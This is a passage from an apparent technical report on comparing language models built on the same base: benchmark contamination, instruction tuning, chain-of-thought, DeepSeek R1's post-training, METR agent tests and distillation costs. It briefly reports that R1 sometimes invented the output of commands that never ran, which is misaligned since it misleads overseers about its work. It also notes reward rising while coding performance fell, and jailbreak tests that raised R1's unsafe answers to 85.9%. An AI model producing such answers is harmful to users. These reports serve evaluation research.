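Contamination means the test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not work out. Training on similar questions instead builds a skill that carries over to new ones, so the two problems need different checks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of benchmarks to separate memorisation of test questions from skill at multiple choice. The standard method for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the same questions appeared with lettered options. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the lead more likely came from skill at multiple choice. On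 MMLU, removing the lettered options cut the newer models' lead from 7 points to 1. These results are averages, so particular models could still be contaminated.

A training question counts as leaked only if it appears in the test that follows. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned models on MMLU's test questions, because MMLU has no formal training set, and evaluated them on its separate validation questions. This was sound for the paper's purpose, but anyone who later gave those models the standard MMLU test would get inflated scores.

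Searching training data for identical text will miss many leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcut-taking by AI agents, cites evidence that paraphrased questions escape such searches and that contamination can also come through datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more thorough search, which checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

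Sharing a base reduces the problem of contamination, because both models have seen any test questions that leaked into pretraining, although post-training may make one of them better at recalling the answers. Leaks during post-training are more serious, since they can favour one model alone. The best protection is a test written after both models finished training. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test, LIMR, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat its base by 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored about a point below it on AIME 2025. This is a warning sign of contamination but not proof, because each contest has only 30 questions.

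### A checklist for same-base comparisons

- Name the fork point, and run both models at the same numerical precision.
- Give the base model solved examples, use each model's proper prompt format, and read some of the answers that the scorer marked wrong.
- Report scores at several equal token budgets and at each model's best setting, with the share of answers that hit the limit.
- Match the tools, scaffold, number of attempts and feedback.
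- Choose temperature and top-p separately for each model, using questions outside the test.
- Keep hardware and software fixed, run small tests at least ten times, and include the error that comes from having few questions.
- Repeat the training as well if the claim is about a training method.
- Include the best ordinary post-trained version of the base as a baseline.
- Where possible, fine-tune both models on the same task data and test them again.
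- Check the training data for paraphrased test questions, and add questions that are newer than both models.

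## Instruction tuning and prompting compared with scale, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found that a little extra training, or just a different prompt, could make a language model match a much larger one on some measures. Increasing size had looked like the main way to improve language models after OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 base model with 175 billion parameters. The new results were the first strong signs that pretraining compute alone does not determine how well a model performs, although many of the most prominent gains came from comparisons with weak baselines.

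### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, and fine-tuned the model on them to produce FLAN. To test it on unseen types of task, they sorted the datasets into 12 types and trained a separate version for each type they tested, leaving that type out of its training. The tuning used about 246 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the size of the pretraining corpus.

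In zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no solved examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But GPT-3 was only 1.3 times larger and had different pretraining, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is more useful because they share a base. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where it gives BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

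| Task | Base, no examples | Base, five or ten examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| StoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| ANLI R1 (does one statement follow from another?) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

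On SST-2, the base model did no better than guessing without examples, but with five examples it nearly matched FLAN, its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning therefore gained 42 points over the base model without examples and 0.3 points over the base model with them. On TriviaQA and French translation, too, most of the zero-shot gain arose because testing the base model without examples understated its ability. The gain was still useful to people who did not want to write examples. On StoryCloze and ANLI, FLAN scored more than 8 points higher than the base model did with examples, which looks more like a real improvement.

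The benefit of instruction tuning also depended on model size. Tuning helped models of 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on unseen types of task, but hurt those of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the training tasks.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues got better results from small models. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 on a similar collection of datasets, with about eight differently worded prompts for each. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 9 of 11 datasets from unseen types of task, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. Even a 3-billion-parameter version improved. They think their results differ from FLAN's because T5 had first learned to fill in missing text and because their prompts were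 more varied.

GPT-3 used roughly four to nine times as much training compute as T5, a smaller difference than the one in size. T5 had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives at most 7.3 × 10²² FLOP, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The formula overstates T5's compute by up to a factor of two because each token passes through only about half of its network.

Prompt wording could matter as much as size. T0 scored 33.7% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt. They also tried ten prompts with GPT-3 on a test of whether one sentence implies another. OpenAI had reported 63.5%, but nine of the ten prompts scored close to chance, with a median of 53%. A small model that beats a large one on a single prompt may have done so only because of the prompt's wording.

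### InstructGPT and human preference

The best-known comparison of the period comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues post-trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, 33,000 for the human comparisons that trained the reward model, and 31,000 for RL. Paid labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and RL together took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

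Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to its base model, GPT-3 of the same size, 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, those figures correspond to leads of about 300 and 155 points, so prompting alone closed nearly half the gap.

Preferring one model's answers does not show that the model can solve harder problems. The test prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and more than half of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Labellers favoured answers that did what the customer wanted, which GPT-3 often failed to do even when it had the knowledge. InstructGPT also made things up less often when a task supplied all the information needed, in 21% of answers compared with 41% for GPT-3. But RL lowered scores on several benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation.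 Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the RL stage, though GPT-3 still scored higher on some of the benchmarks.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows how much human preference for a model's outputs can differ from the model's ability. It tested whether models could follow written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT model of about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time. InstructGPT at the larger size scored 35.6%, slightly below its base model, so success on this task depended far more on size than on instruction tuning.

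Good benchmark scores did not guarantee satisfied users. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data and another on the T0 data. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. All three models had the same base, so the difference came from the post-training. The FLAN and T0 data consisted mostly of tasks with short answers that a program can score, while InstructGPT was trained on the kinds of requests customers made.

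### Chain-of-thought prompting

Prompting can change a model's performance without changing its weights. An ordinary few-shot prompt for a mathematics problem shows the model other problems with only their final answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each example so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. Eight such examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter base model, PaLM, from 17.9% to 56.9% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for these problems, with a second model to check its answers, had reached 55%.

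Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gain. To check whether the model benefited from the extra computation of writing more tokens, they prompted it to write a row of dots before answering, and it did no better than with an ordinary prompt. To check whether the worked examples helped by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they had it write the working after the answer, which also made little difference. The model apparently had to write useful steps first and then build on them.

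Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than with an ordinary prompt. In these experiments, accuracy on hard arithmetic problems rose little with model size under ordinary prompts but steeply under chain-of-thought prompts. A test that used only ordinary prompts would have greatly understated what the larger models could do.

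That size limit did not last. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting*, a 2022 survey, suggested that the quality of pretraining data mattered as well as size. By 2026, a base model with only 4 billion parameters could write out its steps with few errors in Xin's test.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the worked examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. The table shows results for text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model. MultiArith is a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems.

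| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Ordinary examples helped much less here than on SST-2 and TriviaQA, where they had accounted for most of FLAN's gain. The improvement here came mainly from the written reasoning. The phrase also raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, so the effect did not depend on earlier instruction tuning.

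The wording mattered, since the shorter "Let's think" reached only 57.5% on MultiArith. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) found a better phrase through automated search, which raised text-davinci-002's GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%.

Some of the apparent gains came from poor answer extraction. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the phrase and 54.8% with it. The first score is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the scoring program could not find a yes or no in many of the answers. When Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it.

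### Voting over several answers

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step. Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by sampling many chains for each question and taking the most common final answer (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). Unlike pass@k, this method doesn't need an answer key.

Voting across reasoning chains works when correct chains agree and mistakes vary. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its chains and six different wrong answers in 10% each. A single chain will usually be wrong, but a vote over 40 chains will almost always be right. If the model instead makes one particular mistake in 45% of its chains, a vote over many chains will usually choose that mistake. Voting tends to select the answer the model already produces most often, even if that answer is wrong.

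On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to the technical guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Voting also helped when the prompt contained no worked examples. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM scored 43.0% with their prompt phrase alone and 70.1% with the phrase and voting.

This improvement required no training, but it took much more computation to use. Generating forty chains takes about as much computation as generating one chain of the same length with a model 40 times larger, so a fair comparison would apply voting to the larger model too.

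### U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM

By late 2022, Google had also shown that a little more training could improve PaLM. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, continued training it on the same data with different tasks. For half of the new training, PaLM predicted the rest of a passage from its first part, in which each token could attend to all the others instead of only earlier ones. For the other half, it filled in missing spans of text. The extra training used 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16% to the model's training compute.

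The resulting model, U-PaLM, needed about half as much compute as PaLM to reach the same average score on 26 language tasks. A version that started from a partly trained PaLM and used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total matched the finished PaLM, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Davidson and colleagues (2023) later estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from many other techniques.

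That saving corresponded to fairly small differences in benchmark scores. The same extra training raised the finished PaLM from 69.3% to 70.7% on the MMLU knowledge test, and from 54.9% to 58.5% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gain there is slightly less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Kojima and colleagues list 56.9% for PaLM with the same kind of prompt, which would reduce the gain to 1.6 points.

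Scores on some individual tasks rose much more. On a task about whether a series of turns and steps leads back to the starting point, U-PaLM scored 67.0% against PaLM's 55.3%. Even an 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat the original 540-billion-parameter model on this task, though it did not match the larger model in general. Tay and colleagues suggest that the new training helped by letting the model see the whole description at once.

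In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) instruction-tuned PaLM on about 1,800 tasks, some with written reasoning, to produce Flan-PaLM. The tuning used 0.2% as much compute as pretraining and raised the average score across their main benchmarks by 9.4 points. On MMLU, Flan-PaLM scored 72.2%, and 75.2% with chains of thought and voting, so the gains from tuning, prompting and scale could be combined. The same method improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, although FLAN's tuning had hurt LaMDA-PT models of that size.

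Instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter T5 model's MMLU score to 52.4%, well above GPT-3's 43.9%. Some of that lead may come from the practice effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later measured, because the tuning data contained many multiple-choice questions, though not MMLU itself.

### Imitation models and LIMA

In early 2023, developers began fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

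On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They had learned to write in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters often missed the factual errors. Using a larger base model improved performance, but adding imitation data had little effect. Training on examples of one kind of factual question did improve accuracy on that kind, so fine-tuning could still add narrow skills. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

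In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged the fine-tuned model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

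The small dataset is strong evidence for the first part of that argument, since 1,000 examples cannot contain much of what the model knew. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence of ability because it relies on human preference, the measure that had made imitation models look better than they were. LIMA also could not show what much more post-training might add. In 2025, RL on problems with checkable answers, most visibly in DeepSeek's R1, produced much larger gains in mathematics and coding. The view that post-training mainly changes style therefore no longer fits the evidence.

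## Post-trained versions of the open DeepSeek and Qwen bases

DeepSeek built V3, R1-Zero and R1 on one base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so their scores allow a direct comparison of different post-training methods. V3 is the ordinary chat model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone, and R1 with alternating rounds of fine-tuning and RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports scores for R1-Zero and for every stage of R1, and its supplement adds V3's scores.

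The base's pretraining data probably included plenty of worked reasoning. According to the supplement, DeepSeek used web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-generated text. But the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### How GRPO trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek prompted the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own marked section, and gave it one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. These rewards came only from fixed rules, whereas for V3 DeepSeek had also used a second model to score open-ended work.

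The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had also used for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the settings. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, A, by comparing its reward with the others for the same question: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
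4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the objective J:

J = (1/G) Σ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βDᵢ]

G is the number of answers in the group. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability the model now assigns to answer i, divided by the probability it assigned when it wrote the answer. If a quarter of the answers are right, as in the earlier example, right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. J increases if a right answer becomes 20% more probable, which raises its term in the sum from 1.73 to 2.08, or if a wrong answer becomes 20% less probable, which raises its term from −0.58 to −0.46.

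The ratio is needed because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so after the first batch the weights differed from those used to generate the answers. The clip function limits how much credit the algorithm gives for one large change in an answer's probability. In R1's first round of RL, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a right answer stopped receiving credit only once it was 11 times as probable as when it was generated. A lower ε would have discarded the training signal from many tokens, while a higher one could have made training unstable.

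The last term, Dᵢ, is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. It equals q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference copy's probability for the answer divided by the current model's. The penalty is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.31 when the reference copy's is twice as high. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from the base during the run.

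PPO, an older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO's main benefit was therefore that it used less memory and compute.

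R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the MATH dataset, accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there.

The answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model developed its own reasoning strategies. These changes may have come partly from a higher limit on answer length, which DeepSeek doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, and "wait" became common at about the same time.

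### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems, with intermediate models called Dev1 to Dev3.

1. **Dev1:** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero drafted solutions, and V3 and human annotators made them more readable.
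2. **Dev2:** Dev1 went through RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
3. **Dev3:** DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples generated by Dev2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. **R1:** Dev3 went through another 1,700 steps of RL. The rewards combined checkable problems with scores from networks trained to judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

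DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness scores only in the last 400 steps. In longer tests with the helpfulness network, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

The table shows how scores changed. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge open-ended answers. All figures are percentages.

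| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last round of RL hardly changed the mathematics score but greatly improved open-ended answers. This is consistent with the rewards used in that round, since the earlier stages had already focused on reasoning.

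Dev3's AIME score is more surprising, because it matched R1-Zero's without any RL on Dev3's weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the third stage started again from V3-Base, not from Dev2, so Dev3's weights had only been fine-tuned, while R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of RL. Dev3 got the benefit of RL through its training examples. Most of the computation behind its score was therefore outside the training that changed its weights.

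### Where R1 improved on V3

The next table compares the three finished models. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified has real software problems to fix, and SimpleQA has short questions about obscure facts. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and its row gives the percentage of human contestants each model would outperform.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | R1 minus V3 |
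|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 | +37.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | +2.3 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | −2.8 |

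R1 scored about 7 points higher than V3 on both MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified. This cut the error rate by 72% on MATH-500, from 9.8% to 2.7%, but by only 12% on SWE-bench Verified, from 58.0% to 50.8%. R1 improved most on self-contained contest problems, which closely resemble the problems it was trained on in RL.

The gains extended beyond mathematics and science. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1's score rose by 9 points in mathematics, 12 in law and 16 in engineering. The supplement suggests that long reasoning may help the model understand the questions better.

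RL alone produced uneven results in R1-Zero. It beat R1 on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%), but it followed formatting instructions less well than the base model, which scored 58.6% on IF-Eval. Its 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot may also reflect poor formatting rather than weak coding, because that test requires code edits in a particular format and R1-Zero beat V3 at writing contest programs.

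R1 was also easier to misuse than V3. DeepSeek attached harmful questions to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The share of unsafe answers rose from 17.6% to 36.4% for V3 and from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1. DeepSeek's service filters out most such answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without the filter.

#### How far to trust the gap

Chance is unlikely to explain the 40.6-point gap on AIME, even though the test has only 30 questions. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers to each question, and the gap is more than three times the 12-point standard error of a difference between two models on a test of that size. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain it. On an AIME 2025 paper released after R1's training, V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3.

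DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on reasoning examples from an internal version of R1, so the gap between V3 and R1 probably understates the total effect of reasoning training. R1-Zero's score at the start of its training run, 15.6%, is closer to what the base could do without any post-training, although a better prompt might have raised it.

Part of the gap may come from the length of R1's answers. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 contest problems. DeepSeek checked whether a model without this training could catch up by using more tokens, but it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than V3. Voting over 16 answers used more tokens in total than R1 and barely improved GPT-4o's score, which suggests that extra tokens alone would not close the gap for V3 either.

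With majority voting, R1-Zero scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 (26 of the 30 problems) using 16 answers per question, and R1 reached the same score using 64. R1's small lead over R1-Zero therefore disappears with voting. Voted scores need a separate comparison because comparing R1's voted score with V3's single-answer score would make the gap look 7 points larger.

### METR's tests on longer tasks

METR tested V3 and R1 on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Unlike contest problems, which a model can answer in one reply, these tasks required the model to act as an agent, running commands and responding to the results. METR timed human experts on most of the tasks, then estimated how long a task, measured in human time, each model could complete with a 50% success rate.

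METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1 at slightly over 35 minutes and V3 at slightly under 33. R1 was also only marginally better on RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research tasks. METR called the small difference surprising because R1 was far better than V3 at contest programming.

A later test found a larger difference. In June 2025, METR ran both models eight times on each of 131 tasks and added a set of very short ones. It estimated that R1 could handle 27-minute tasks and V3 18-minute tasks, a difference of about 46% before rounding. The 95% intervals ran from about 14 to 51 minutes for R1 and from 9 to 35 for V3. Although the intervals overlap, the difference could still be real, because both models faced the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower both estimates. R1's average score across the tasks was 51.9%, against 47.4% for V3. This 4.5-point lead is closer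 to R1's lead on SWE-bench Verified than to its lead on contest problems.

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the test setup. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had put V3 at about 30 minutes, so three reports gave the same model estimates of 30, 33 and 18 minutes. Comparing the two models within a report is safer than comparing them across reports.

METR's tests may also have understated what R1 could do. R1 did not support tool calls at the time, so METR had it write commands as blocks of text. It sometimes invented the result of a command that had never run, or issued several commands when the instructions allowed only one. METR spent less than a week adjusting the scaffold, and this noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks. METR thought basic training for agent work might improve them much more.

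DeepSeek's results suggest that poor tool use was not the whole problem. It ran SWE-bench Verified through a fixed procedure in which the model does not choose its own actions, and R1's gain was still small. DeepSeek attributes this to having very little RL data for software engineering. R1's training most likely improved the skills it covered and carried over only weakly to long tasks. This result applies to R1's recipe in early 2025 and does not show that RL cannot improve agents. DeepSeek later trained a specialist model in agentic coding for V3.2.

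### The cost of R1's later training

R1's post-training was cheap compared with the pretraining of its base. The table gives DeepSeek's figures in chip-hours, all on H800 chips.

| Training | Chip-hours | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,664,000 | 100% |
| V3's post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
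| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |

The last three rows total 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000. After some commentators doubted the pretraining figure, Epoch AI examined it and found it plausible for a model of this design.

R1's share is 1.5% if only the last row counts as its training, and 5.5% if R1-Zero and the data creation also count. The larger figure better reflects what R1 required, because R1's first fine-tuning examples came from R1-Zero. The choice matters for laws that count training compute. Even the 5.5% figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and two other methods that DeepSeek tried without success. The share measured in FLOP is probably below 5.5%, though, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when generating text than in pretraining.

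Post-training therefore raised the AIME score by 40 points with about a twentieth of the chip time used for pretraining. It raised the MMLU score by only 2 points, so a single number can't summarize its effect on capability.

### Five recipes for Qwen2.5-32B

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters makes it possible to compare recipes from different groups. Alibaba's own instruct model is the ordinary post-trained version. The other four models aim at long reasoning:

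- **s1-32B:** Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the instruct model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality.
- **Qwen2.5-32B-Zero:** DeepSeek trained the base with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, using much the same method as for R1-Zero.
- **R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on the 800,000 examples it had used for Dev3, and did no RL afterwards.
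- **QwQ-32B-Preview:** This was an early version of Alibaba's own reasoning model. DeepSeek included it for comparison without naming the checkpoint it started from, so it is a weaker same-base comparison than the others.

The table gives their scores in per cent. The AIME columns keep single answers and majority votes over 64 answers apart.

| Model | Starts from | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, majority vote | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
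|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Instruct | 50 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Base | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Not named | 50.0 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Base | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The first three models are too close on AIME to rank. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B beats Qwen2.5-32B-Zero by 26 points on AIME, 17 on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning evidently worked much better for this base than a long run of RL.

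s1-32B's score does not show what 1,000 examples can do for an untouched base, because Alibaba had already post-trained the instruct model. DeepSeek's distilled models differ in the same way. Most of them start from base models, but the 70-billion-parameter version starts from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

Muennighoff and colleagues also made s1-32B reason for longer without more training, using a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Budget forcing can also cut the reasoning short. A comparison between s1-32B and another model should give the score without budget forcing unless both models use it.

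*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes s1's result as evidence that reasoning ability is already "latent in pretrained weights". The result is consistent with that view, but it is weaker evidence because s1 started from an instruct model and was trained on another model's reasoning. Testing the claim properly requires comparing what the base and trained models can do over many attempts.

Answer length also differs between models of this size. In *Plan and Budget* (2025), QwQ-32B wrote 61% to 69% more tokens than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in three test conditions. In the condition with the 69% difference, QwQ-32B scored 44.2% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 42.3%. That lead might disappear if both models had the same token budget.

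#### Instruct models compared with direct RL

DeepSeek compared direct RL with ordinary instruction tuning on a smaller Qwen base, Qwen2-Math-7B. After about 10,000 steps of RL, DeepSeek's version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's instruct version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Alibaba released the base in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared, so the base had probably not been trained on reasoning traces from such models.

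Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite order for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose instruct version beat an RL-trained one on MATH-500. The bases, tests and amount of RL differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they do show that RL does not always beat instruction tuning.

### What distillation borrows

A distilled student can be very cheap to train because its teacher has already done the expensive part.

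For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the cost is easy to estimate. The 800,000 examples contain about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. With C ≈ 6ND,

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.6 to 12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is less than a thousandth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain V3-Base. But the student's training compute excludes V3-Base's pretraining and the RL that produced Dev2, both of which were needed to create the examples. s1-32B also relied on a teacher. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning in its 1,000 examples, and a later version, s1.1, used R1's reasoning instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

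Adding all of the teacher's compute to each student's total would overstate the compute used. DeepSeek trained six students on the same examples, so this method would count the same computation six times.

DeepSeek's results also allow a comparison of two training recipes on two bases. DeepSeek trained Dev3 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same 800,000 examples, and it trained R1-Zero and Qwen2.5-32B-Zero with RL alone.

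| Recipe | Benchmark | V3-Base | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 47.0% |
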